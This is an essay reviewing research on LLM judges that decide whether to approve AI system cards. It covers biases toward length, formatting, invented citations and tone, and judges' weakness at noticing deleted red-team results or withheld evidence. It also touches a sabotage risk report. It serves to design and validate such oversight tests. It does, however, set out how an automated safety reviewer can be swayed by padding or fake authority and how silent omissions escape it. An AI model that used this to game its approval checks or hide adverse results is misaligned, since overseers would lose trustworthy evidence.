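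The judges' strongest preferences were for formatting. Soumik gave them the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. The markdown scores in the table average over both orders of presentation. Four of the judges chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. GPT-4o's rate was close to that of Soumik and a volunteer, who compared 30 of these pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, though they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs.

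The preference for markdown was generally stronger on technical questions than on creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics and facts but showed no overall preference for stories and poems. System cards are technical documents, so their formatting could matter a good deal. But Soumik compared fully formatted text with text that had no formatting. Deleting the red-team section removes only one heading and one table from a card with plenty of others, so the effect could be far weaker.

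### Do newer judges still prefer longer answers?

Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and none of the five judges is current. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o mini, and most were below 0.005. They conclude that verbosity bias no longer needs to be a main concern when validating judges, at least when judges compare two answers under a standard prompt.

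Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because all five of Soumik's judges are among the 21. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 in Soumik's test and has a correlation of 0.0011 in Norman and colleagues' test. The two studies use different measures and different kinds of answers. Norman and colleagues used answers that chatbots had written independently, which often differ in quality. A judge might use length only to break ties, so padding would sway it between two equivalent answers but seldom when one is clearly better.

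*AudioJudge* (2025), which tests models that judge spoken answers, provides some support for this. When two answers had received equal ratings, every model tested preferred the longer one. Such ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the bias hardly changed the overall ranking of the systems.

The correlations that Norman and colleagues report are also puzzlingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce correlations of around 0.02, positive or negative, and all 21 are about half that size or less. The judges saw the same pairs, so their errors may be correlated, but the result is still a little odd. People also tend to prefer longer answers, so a judge with no length bias that merely agreed with them should show some positive correlation. Norman and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that the bias has gone. They used one prompt and switched off the built-in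 reasoning of seven models.

More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), from October, reports verbosity-related errors of 22% and 16% on two datasets, which its method reduced to about 6% and 4%. On the first dataset, two standard techniques for recalibrating a model's confidence left the error at 19% to 20%.

### Detail and invented authority

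Detail and length usually go together. To separate them, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. One question asks for the name of a park. The correct answer is that the image doesn't show it, but the other answer gives an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that nobody could tell from the image.

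They call this preference informativeness bias. To measure it, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. They then compared how often the judge agreed with human raters when the raters had preferred the more informative answer and when they had preferred the less informative one. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's agreement with the raters was 59 percentage points higher in the first case, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 41 points higher.

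When Zou and colleagues equalised the lengths of the answers, these gaps fell to 45 and 34 points. Across four models and two benchmarks, equalising length removed between about a sixth and two-fifths of the bias. If something similar holds for system cards, restoring a cut card to its original length would remove less than half of the bias.

Some of this bias probably comes from the instructions. Common judging prompts list depth and level of detail as things to consider, so a judge that rewards detail is partly following instructions. A prompt for an approval test can leave those words out. Zou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to help define the bias they then measured in it, although they found the bias in the other models as well.

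Removing the image increased the bias, as one would expect, because the judge could no longer check either answer. A judge of a system card similarly can't inspect the 200 attacks, so "194 of 200" may raise its rating partly because the figure is so exact.

References can have a similar effect even when they are fake. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, made automatic changes to one of two answers and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. They also asked each judge twice about unchanged answers, because some verdicts change by chance. ChatGPT gave the same verdict 91% of the time when the answers were unchanged, but 66% of the time after they inserted an invented citation. For GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 86% and 85%, so the citation hardly mattered. The effect on the other four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, fell between these two. Invented books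 and quotations changed more verdicts than invented web addresses.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* reports that Chen and colleagues also found judges vulnerable to authority cues and attractive formatting. In the invented card, the two experts who grade each attack are an authority cue, and removing the red-team section removes them. The same would happen to a statement from an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute's section in the Opus 5 card. A real outside check, unlike an invented citation, is a good reason to trust a result, so a judge that becomes more cautious without one isn't necessarily biased.

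Ye and colleagues noticed that judges gave citations as a reason for their verdicts. In another test, judges scored answers higher when the answers were described as revisions, but their explanations never mentioned this. Stated reasons therefore reveal only some of these biases.

### Tone, hedging and informal wording

Emotional wording changed more verdicts than padding did in experiments by Ye and colleagues. Both tests used the same questions, and the judges gave the same verdict on unchanged answers at least 97% of the time. After padding, 88% to 98% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the judge, compared with 65% to 80% after the researchers rewrote an answer in an emotional tone. The judges generally preferred the unemotional version, and fearful wording had the largest effect.

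The rewritten answers were much more emotional than anything in a system card. In one example, a statement about which of two numbers is larger begins with "Regrettably" and includes a lament about the cruelty of reality. Hedging is a more realistic concern for system cards, because developers include many caveats in them.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a way to test whether judges respond to how confident an answer sounds. GPT-4o rewrites each answer with phrases that express confidence, such as "very confidently", or doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and the researchers keep a neutral version for comparison. They choose the phrases based on how often they occur in real use. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Lee and colleagues found that LLM judges penalise expressions of uncertainty but humans don't.

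If a judge penalizes hedging, that could hide a real effect of deleting evidence. Deleting the red-team result should lower approval, but deleting the caveat that the attackers had two days might raise it, and the two effects could partly cancel out. However, the caveat also limits what the test can prove, unlike an "I'm not sure" added to a finished answer, so a judge that trusts the test less because of the caveat may be reading carefully.

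Language-model judges have given texts lower scores for informal wording even when grading them one at a time. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models, from the LLaMA and Qwen families, graded answers on a ten-point scale. Informal language lowered essay scores by 1.9 points with LLaMA and 1.2 with Qwen, and grammar errors lowered them by 0.6 and 0.3. In mathematics and programming, only one change of wording had a statistically significant effect. Style is arguably part of essay quality, so some of the lost points may be fair. For a mock card, the practical risk is the text a researcher writes to fill the gap left by a deletion. If it is more informal than the text around it, it could introduce a tone effect that the deletion alone would not have had.

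### From two short answers to one long document

In Soumik's experiment the judge saw two answers, one nearly three times as long as the other. In an approval test the judge sees only the 5,310-word card, not the 6,000-word version, so it could react to length only by comparing the card with an expected length for such documents. The difference in length is also proportionally much smaller than in Soumik's experiment, though it amounts to more words than Soumik's longest answers had.

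Essay grading is a closer comparison because the model scores each text alone. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) finds that models differ from human graders mainly in overall strictness and do not generally give length too much weight. On one dataset, ELLIPSE, however, the model's scores followed length more closely than the human scores did.

The smallest models can err in the opposite direction. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), models with fewer than three billion parameters increasingly underrated essays as length increased, in eleven of twelve combinations of model and method. A formula that used only an essay's length agreed with the human scores better than any of the models did. Longer essays evidently tended to be better, and the models made too little use of that. An ideal judge therefore wouldn't necessarily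 ignore length.

Reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, can also rate each text separately. Hu and colleagues had ten of them score concise, ordinary and detailed answers by GPT-4, and the average scores were 1.2, 3.2 and 4.1. A preference for fuller answers can therefore appear without a side-by-side comparison. However, the longer answers also contained more information, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

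The judge's task also differs. Graders and chatbot judges rate how good a text is, and a fuller answer is often better. In an approval test, the judge decides whether a system is safe enough to release. A longer card might look more thorough and make approval more likely, or it might reveal more problems and make approval less likely, so even the direction of the length effect in chatbot comparisons may not carry over. There is also no way to convert a bias score of +0.44 or a loss of 1.9 points out of ten into a change in approval rate.

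The effect on approval would also depend on how close the card is to the judge's threshold. Suppose, for example, that shortening a card lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.3. A borderline card approved in 60% of runs would drop to about 53%. A card approved in 98% of runs would drop to about 97.3%, a difference that would almost certainly go undetected even with 400 runs per arm. Finding no length effect on a card that is nearly always approved therefore wouldn't show that the judge ignores length when the decision is close.

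## Do language models notice that a result is missing?

A judge can approve the cut card less often without noticing that the red-team test is gone. The card has one fewer favourable result, so it is less reassuring, and any of the side effects could also lower approval.

An unchanged approval rate is just as ambiguous. The judge may have noticed the gap and found the remaining evidence sufficient, or it may have missed the gap. Only the first would show tolerance of risk. A checklist could help a judge that misses gaps, but a judge that notices them and approves anyway needs stricter instructions. The problem is worst with silent omissions, which leave no mark in the text to prompt the judge to look for what is missing.

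### Clinical notes with one fact removed

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where software called an AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by Sebastian Fox and three colleagues, tests whether a judge that reads both the transcript and the note can tell when the note leaves something out. They took 112 notes that they had checked and repaired against the transcripts, and made 293 versions with one fact deleted and 202 with one piece of content added or altered. In 150 of the deletions the fact was completely gone, and in the other 143 some trace of it remained elsewhere in the note.

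Fox and colleagues built eight judges from a single GPT-family model by combining two options for each of three settings. They asked the judge about accuracy alone or about both accuracy and completeness, requested either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and used either one answer or eight answers combined.

The judge scored each note separately. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the flawed note got a lower score than the intact one, counting ties as half, so a judge that can't tell them apart gets 0.5. The last two columns give the share of notes that each judge flagged.

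| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Discrimination, added or altered | Discrimination, missing | Flagged, fact missing | Flagged, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
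| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing facts. Two of the judges flagged about 40% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged 32% of the intact notes.

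The paired scores resemble the two arms of a deletion experiment, because the judge sees one version at a time. A value near 0.5 suggests that neither the missing fact nor the slightly shorter text changed the score much. This is weak evidence about length, however, because one fact is a small part of a note and coarse scores can hide small shifts. With one of the scored designs, the two versions tied in 63% of pairs.

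The best of the eight judges did somewhat better on important facts, with a discrimination of 0.68 for facts graded critical and 0.57 for peripheral ones. Its discrimination was 0.69 when the fact was completely gone, but only 0.53 when the note restated it elsewhere. A researcher who deletes the red-team section but leaves its results in the executive summary creates a situation much like the second one.

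People may not share this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught missing information about as often as wrong information, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task and texts differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why rewording failed and a list helped

Changing the prompt, the answer format or the number of votes mostly made the judges flag more or fewer notes overall, whether or not anything was missing. One change of wording did slightly better. Fox and colleagues' company already used a judge whose prompt said that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that exclusion lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, but doing that and adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions of the prompt flagged 12.1% of intact notes, above the 10% that Fox and colleagues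 consider tolerable. They also tried software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, but it produced no reliable gain on notes it hadn't seen.

They argue that an omission gives the judge nothing to point at. Their remedy was to replace the open question of whether anything is missing with a series of specific ones:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that the note should contain, about 39 on average.
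2. A second step drops weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge says for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt that let the judge reason and told it to list the facts and then check each one flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. Even this better method missed nearly two-thirds of the altered notes. Fox and colleagues chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, though the rules still worked on the larger set of notes. In the 57 cases where the note restated the missing fact elsewhere, the pipeline caught none and the single prompt caught four.

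The list explains only part of the improvement. In a separate test on 131 of the deletions, an ordinary judge had a discrimination of 0.57. Giving it the list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which asked for a separate answer on each fact, reached 0.79.

A list can also include too much. A cruder method that checked about 62 facts per consultation, without filtering out unimportant ones, flagged 98.7% of the intact notes. A judge that checked a system card against every item in a long reporting standard might similarly flag nearly every card, including the complete one.

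### Reasoning, other models and real notes

All four authors work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. One of them, a doctor, settled ten disagreements between the pipeline and the best ordinary judge, and sided with the pipeline every time. On the other hand, they have released the altered notes, the prompts and the judgements, and they report that the cheap single prompt caught more omissions than the pipeline.

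A more serious limit here is that the eight judges ran with reasoning off and each answer capped at 1,024 tokens. Someone testing a judge on a release decision would probably let it reason. A high reasoning setting raised performance on missing facts from 0.57 to 0.67 for the plain prompt, which asked for one score on accuracy and completeness, but hardly helped a handwritten prompt designed to find omissions. Reasoning also helped with added and altered content, so the difference between the two kinds of error didn't shrink.

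Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, but 0.55 and 0.68 on missing facts. It was still better than the GPT-family judge at judging single notes. With the more thorough prompt, it flagged 19.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.1% of the intact ones, whereas the GPT-family judge flagged 4.7% and 5.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro can't run with reasoning fully off, so some of its advantage may come from reasoning. Both families seem to be weak at detecting omissions, but one judge's detection rate is a poor predictor of another's.

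The flag rates also changed on real notes written by three commercial scribes. The single prompt flagged 85% of notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of notes in which an earlier review had found no problem. Real notes leave out many small things, so a strict judge finds something missing almost everywhere. A mock card with as many gaps as a real one would probably cause the same problem, because the judge could name a dozen absent items even in the complete version.

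### A system card comes without a transcript

The judges of clinical notes had the transcript, so they could in principle find every missing fact by comparing the two. A judge of a system card has no record of the tests the developer ran, so it can only compare the card with its own idea of what such a card should contain.

Language models are much worse at finding errors when the source is withheld. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three model judges check statements with and without the source material. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty statements flagged and the share of sound ones left alone. Guessing would score 0.5, the best judge without the source scored 0.587, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. This gap held even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In one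 example, an assistant said the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The judge found nothing wrong with this cautious answer until it saw the passages, one of which gave a price range.

These were errors rather than omissions, but the same difficulty should apply to a deleted test, because a judge that sees only the card has to think of the test unprompted.

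Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that someone reviewing an answer key can challenge a wrong entry because it is on the page, but has to come up with a missing one. In their tests, models caught wrongly included entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. After they subtracted false alarms on undamaged keys, detection was 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for missing ones, and the figure for missing entries is compatible with zero. The models in these tests also ran without reasoning.

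A judge may make mistakes when it lists the tests it expects. Chen and colleagues showed models a short list of words and a rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. The models were much better at judging whether a single word fit the rule than at listing all the words that did. On F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong entries, one family of models scored 0.60 to 0.77 at judging and 0.26 to 0.48 at listing. Reasoning nearly closed the gap for GPT-5.1 on tasks like this. But a system card has no equally short and exact rule for what it must contain, so a judge might leave red-teaming off its list.

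The researcher could supply the expectations instead. When Kumar and colleagues stated the requirements an answer had to meet, this reduced false complaints more than any other input they tried, although only providing the source document improved error detection. Attaching another developer's card as an example might increase false complaints, because in one of their tests a plausible but wrong source document raised them from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Either kind of help would also tell the judge what to look for, so the experiment would no longer measure whether the judge notices a gap on its own.

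In some ways, a missing result is easier to notice in a system card than in a clinical note. The red-team test is one of only five pieces of safety evidence in the invented card, whereas the medical judges were looking for one fact among dozens. If the rest of the card describes a filter, a reader might also wonder how well it works. Nobody seems to have measured whether these advantages make up for the lack of a transcript.

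### Visible gaps and imaginary ones

A model can notice that evidence is missing when the text still contains the claim that needs it. *LLMs as Judges* gives an example from the safety case for a pump that delivers painkillers. One branch contains a claim that the designers have dealt with the danger of an overdose, but no evidence for it. DeepSeek-R1 identified the unsupported claim and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. The prompt included instructions to review the argument and a worked example, so this was easier than spotting an unannounced gap during a release decision.

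The overall results of that study are hard to interpret because it had no answer key. Two assessors rated a sample of the reviews, and one of them rated the full set. The four models' own scores agreed with one another no better than chance on most measures, and some reviews referred to parts of the safety case that didn't exist.

In the pump example, if the researcher deletes the red-team section but leaves "misuse risk is low because the filter held", the judge has an unsupported claim to question. Deleting that line as well removes the clue. A thorough edit therefore makes the missing result harder to notice, and approval may differ between a careless edit and a thorough one for that reason alone. Unsupported claims don't always arouse suspicion, though. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports that a model gave papers higher scores when they contained exaggerated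 praise of their own results.

Studies of scientific reviewing suggest that models can miss serious defects even when they have the whole paper. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) found that introducing faulty logic had no significant effect on the reviews that automatic systems wrote. In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025), Xu, Zhao and colleagues planted weaknesses in good papers and reported that models identified limitations better when they could look up related research. That fits the idea that a reviewer needs some outside standard, although a planted weakness isn't necessarily a missing section. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested deleted text specifically and found that models are poor at identifying what was removed, even when they can compare the edited document with the original.

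Models also report gaps that aren't there. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examines AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. It collects 37 cases in which the reviewer said something was missing when the paper provided it, sometimes in another section or in the supplementary material. The study attributes these errors to the models' handling of long inputs, which they had to summarise when they ran out of context space. A 6,000-word card shouldn't cause that problem, but a judge could still overlook a result in an unexpected section.

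### Asking the judge afterwards

To check whether the judge noticed the gap, the researcher can ask it after the verdict which evidence it expected to find in the card but didn't. Mentioning missing evidence earlier, in the approval prompt, could change the verdict. In the clinical study, adding completeness to the single yes/no prompt raised the share of intact notes that the judge flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%. A similar hint might lower approval of both cards.

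The researcher can then ask a third question, whether the card reports the red-team test. This should be mixed with questions about tests that are in the card and tests that were in neither version, so that the answer isn't obvious. If the judge doesn't mention the red-team test at first but correctly answers that it is absent when asked, it read the card accurately and had only failed to consider the test. If it answers that the test is present, it has misread the card or invented a result.

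The researcher should ask the same questions about the complete card to find out how often the judge claims that the test is missing when it isn't. Suppose that each card gets 400 runs, with these invented results:

| Card and answer to the open question | Runs | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, judge says the red-team test is missing | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Complete, judge doesn't mention it | 380 | 310 (82%) |
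| Cut, judge says the red-team test is missing | 120 | 60 (50%) |
| Cut, judge doesn't mention it | 280 | 224 (80%) |

Approval falls from 80% on the complete card to 71% on the cut one. The judge reports the missing test in 30% of runs on the cut card, but it also reports the test missing in 5% of runs on the complete card, so the deletion accounts for about 25 percentage points of the reports. The judge still approves in half the runs where it reports the gap. However, 224 of the 284 approvals of the cut card come from runs that never mention the gap, so it would be wrong to describe this judge mainly as willing to accept missing evidence.

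The answers don't prove what the judge noticed before its verdict, because the question itself may prompt it to look for missing results. A mention of the missing test in the original explanation is better evidence. If the explanation doesn't mention the test, that is only weak evidence that the judge didn't notice, since the models in Tafveez's experiment often changed their decision without acknowledging what had changed in the prompt.

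Splitting the runs also creates a selection problem, because runs aren't randomly assigned to notice the gap. A judge that has just refused may list missing tests to justify the refusal, which would exaggerate the effect of noticing. The more sceptical runs may also be more likely to report the gap. The remaining runs would then be unusually lenient, and their 80% approval could hide a real effect of length or tone.

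## What does a placeholder tell the reader?

A researcher can leave a placeholder instead of silently deleting the red-team test. In the invented card, the 600-word section might shrink to its heading and the line "Results withheld". Later sections keep their numbers, the three cross-references still point to an existing section, and the judge can see that something is missing.

A placeholder barely restores the card's length, because a heading and one line add perhaps ten words to the 5,310 that remain. Restoring the rest would take ordinary text, which has its own risks. Marking the other six passages as well would make the card look heavily censored, but marking only the main section would leave no sign that two sentences were removed from the executive summary.

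A placeholder such as "Results withheld" also implies that the test took place and that the developer knows the result. Neither the complete card nor the one with results removed without notice contains a claim that the developer is withholding a result.

### How much a marker helps a model find a gap

The main experiment on placeholders is *AbsenceBench*, by Harvey Yiyun Fu and five colleagues. They gave language models an original document next to a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks covered three domains:

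- poems of 100 to 1,000 lines;
- sequences of numbers in ascending, descending or random order;
- GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software code.

Fu and colleagues scored the answers by F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a line only if the model reproduced it exactly. A simple program could get every answer right. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 with reasoning and 66.9 without, GPT-4o scored 42.0, and Mixtral 8x7B came last with 14.7. No model scored above 40 on code.

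Models found added text much more easily than removed text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

They then reran the original task on the same three models with a marker at every gap. One marker was a tag with the words "missing line", and the other was a row of ten underlines. The table gives average scores over the three domains, with reasoning off for Claude.

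| Model | No marker | "Missing line" tag | Ten underlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |

The tag raised scores by 16 to 22 points and the underlines by 11 to 14. The underlines contain no words, yet they produced between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the tag's gain, depending on the model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a mark in the right place. In the detailed results, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1-mini have identical scores on code both with the tag (46.8) and with the underlines (36.5), which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

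Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to how transformers, the networks these models are built on, process text. A transformer attends from one position in the text to others and finds the relevant ones through internal labels called keys. Deleted text has no position and no key, so the model has nothing to attend to unless a marker takes its place. The results fit this hypothesis but don't establish it, because marked gaps would also help a person comparing two long poems, and the evidence comes from the models' answers rather than from measurements of attention.

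The size of the gain doesn't carry over to an approval test. In AbsenceBench, the model had the original document, so it could use a marker to find the part to copy. A judge that reads "Results withheld" can tell immediately that a result is missing but can't recover it. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only literal deletions, not missing evidence or reasoning steps, tried only two prompts, and calculated no error bars.

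A search found no AbsenceBench scores for newer models. In the answer-key experiments by Chen and colleagues, small models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones, compared with only 1.4 to 1.5 times for a frontier model. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the frontier model's greater willingness to add entries, not to a better ability to find the missing ones.

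In their study of clinical notes, Fox and colleagues point out that an evaluator can't repair omissions with markers, because where the markers belong is the very thing the evaluator is trying to find. A researcher who made the deletion knows where it is, but marking it gives the judge the answer.

### Different wordings make different claims

The wording of a placeholder matters because a rational reader should draw different conclusions from each version.

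| Placeholder | What it implies about the red-team test | What a rational reader should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Not conducted" | No result exists | The filter is as likely to fail as any other untested filter, unless the developer avoided the test for fear of the result |
| "Pending" | The result will come later | The same for now, but waiting makes sense if delay is cheap |
| "Withheld for security" | The developer knows the result and gives a reason for hiding it | It depends on whether the developer would also have hidden a good result |
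| "Redacted" | Someone removed text, for a reason not given | Much the same, with more doubt about the reason, though other reviewers may have seen the full text |
| A heading with nothing under it | Any of these, or an unfinished draft | Very little about the filter until the developer explains the blank |

These conclusions can be far apart, as two examples with invented numbers show. If one filter in ten fails and developers skip the test for reasons unrelated to the filter's quality, "not conducted" leaves the chance of failure at 10%. In the earlier example, where developers hid half of the failures but only 5% of the passes, a withheld result raised that chance to 53%.

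A believable security reason lowers that figure. Suppose security rules prevent developers from publishing 30% of results, good or bad, and that developers treat the remaining 70% as before. They then withhold 65% of failures and 33.5% of passes, and the chance of failure after a withheld result is

0.1 × 0.65 / (0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.335) ≈ 18%.

A judge that accepts at most a 15% chance of failure would approve the card with no test and refuse the card with a withheld test result. An untested filter has an average chance of failure, while a withheld result is more likely to be bad, so this threshold rewards the developer who did less work, even though that looks perverse. A judge that requires evidence for every safeguard would refuse both cards.

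The security reason is also more believable for some parts of the red-team section than for others. The text of a successful attack could help someone repeat it, but the total, 194 out of 200, would help an attacker very little. A careful reader might ask why the developer withheld that too.

### Why a withheld result may be a bad one

Economists have a formal argument for assuming the worst about withheld information. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) credits it to Grossman, Milgrom and others writing around 1980. Suppose red-team results come in five equally common grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and every developer wants readers to think well of its filter.

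1. If readers take a withheld result to be average, a 3, developers with a 4 or 5 gain by publishing.
2. The withheld results are then 1s, 2s and 3s, with an average of 2, so developers with a 3 also gain by publishing.
3. That leaves 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so developers with a 2 publish as well.
4. Only the 1s remain, and readers can correctly assume the worst about any withheld result.

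Economists call this unravelling. It requires that developers can't misreport a result, that publishing costs little or nothing, that readers know the developer has a result, and that developers and readers both work through every step of the reasoning.

Unravelling requires readers to know that a result exists, and placeholders differ in whether they show this. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more. A judge reading a silently cut card or an empty section is in this position. "Withheld" shows the judge that a result exists, so the argument for assuming the worst applies to it much more strongly.

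The placeholder "withheld for security" weakens the requirement that publishing cost little. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models senders who each face a disclosure cost that only they know. Uncertainty about the cost in this model can lead senders to disclose unfavourable news systematically, so readers can't simply treat silence as the worst case. A judge of the invented card can't observe the developer's security costs either, and has to decide how far to believe the stated reason.

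The placeholder "Not conducted" does not remove all suspicion. Jin and colleagues cite a theory by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers avoid collecting data on their products so that nobody can later demand it. A developer that expected its filter to fail might skip the red-team test for the same reason.

### People are often too trusting, and sometimes too harsh

Jin and colleagues tested the argument on 324 people, who played 45 rounds of a game. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or leave the receiver's screen blank. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

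Senders mostly behaved as the theory predicts. They reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s but only 11% of the 1s. However, they reported just 44.5% of the 2s, when in theory they should report them all. Receivers should in theory guess 1 after a blank, but they guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average, or 1.9 if they learned the real number after every round.

A guess of 1 would have been too low, because senders also hid some higher numbers. The average of the numbers they hid is a better standard. In a version with numbers up to 10, that average was 2.6 and receivers guessed 3.4, so they were still too trusting. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) cites a study with similar results outside the laboratory, in the property market, even though neither buyers nor sellers there are professionals.

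The instructions told the players that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen not to report. The receivers therefore knew that a number existed and that the sender had hidden it, so in this respect the game is more like a card marked "withheld" than a silent deletion.

Good news elsewhere can make readers even more trusting. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public signal related to the sender's secret. When the signal was more favourable, receivers guessed higher after the sender stayed silent, and senders disclosed less. The other four results in the invented card could work similarly. If the assistant reliably refuses harmful requests, a judge may assume that its filter also did well, and approve more readily than if the other results were mediocre.

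Readers can also be harsher than the evidence warrants. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments in which people thought badly of those who chose to withhold personal information, because they found them less trustworthy. In one experiment, participants acting as employers chose between a candidate who admitted to getting an F and one who declined to disclose a grade. PBS reports that they picked the candidate with the F 89% of the time, although the other candidate's grade couldn't have been worse.

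The two sets of experiments may be compatible. Receivers in the number game were estimating a number, while the employers were deciding whom to trust after a candidate had refused to answer a direct question. A judge of a system card does some of both, so "withheld" might barely change its estimate of the filter's quality but still reduce its trust in the developer. John and colleagues found that people judged deliberate hiding harshly, so "pending" should reduce trust less than "withheld". The effect of "not conducted" is harder to predict, because a developer may also skip a test deliberately.

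### No direct test on language models

A search found no experiment that tests whether language models follow the disclosure argument. The closest is *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), in which models play the court in old London criminal trials and receive the evidence over three rounds, with the most incriminating items either first or last. Without special instructions, the large models revised their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires.

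Weighing the evidence that has arrived is a different skill from asking why other evidence hasn't. The court eventually saw all the evidence, in an order set by a fixed rule, so no prosecutor was choosing what to hide.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), models acted as customers who depended on an expert to choose the right service. They mostly stayed away when the prices gave the expert a reason to cheat them, but ignored that incentive when prices were low enough. This suggests that models can consider a seller's motives but don't do so reliably. It is weak evidence of how a judge would read "withheld", because the customers were responding to prices rather than to a missing result.

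A researcher could test the argument by asking the judge, in separate runs, how likely it is that the filter failed its test. A judge that follows the argument should give a higher estimate for "withheld" than for "not conducted". Similar estimates for every wording would suggest that the judge treats all gaps alike. In that case, a large drop in approval would probably be due to something other than the judge's inferences about the filter.

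### How real risk reports mark what they leave out

Real documents help show which placeholders look natural. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* is a public assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that lead to catastrophe. Anthropic says in the introduction that it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, as well as commercially sensitive text whose publication would bring too little public benefit.

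Anthropic marks individual gaps with short footnotes. In one, attached to a comparison of Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Anthropic says it redacted some content to protect intellectual property. In another, on the rule that a second employee must approve access to the model's weights, it gives public safety as the reason.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) omits a whole appendix. The heading "7.7 [Appendix redacted]" appears in both the table of contents and the text, with a footnote that again cites public safety. The next appendix is still 7.8. Anthropic removed even the title, so a reader can't tell what the appendix was about.

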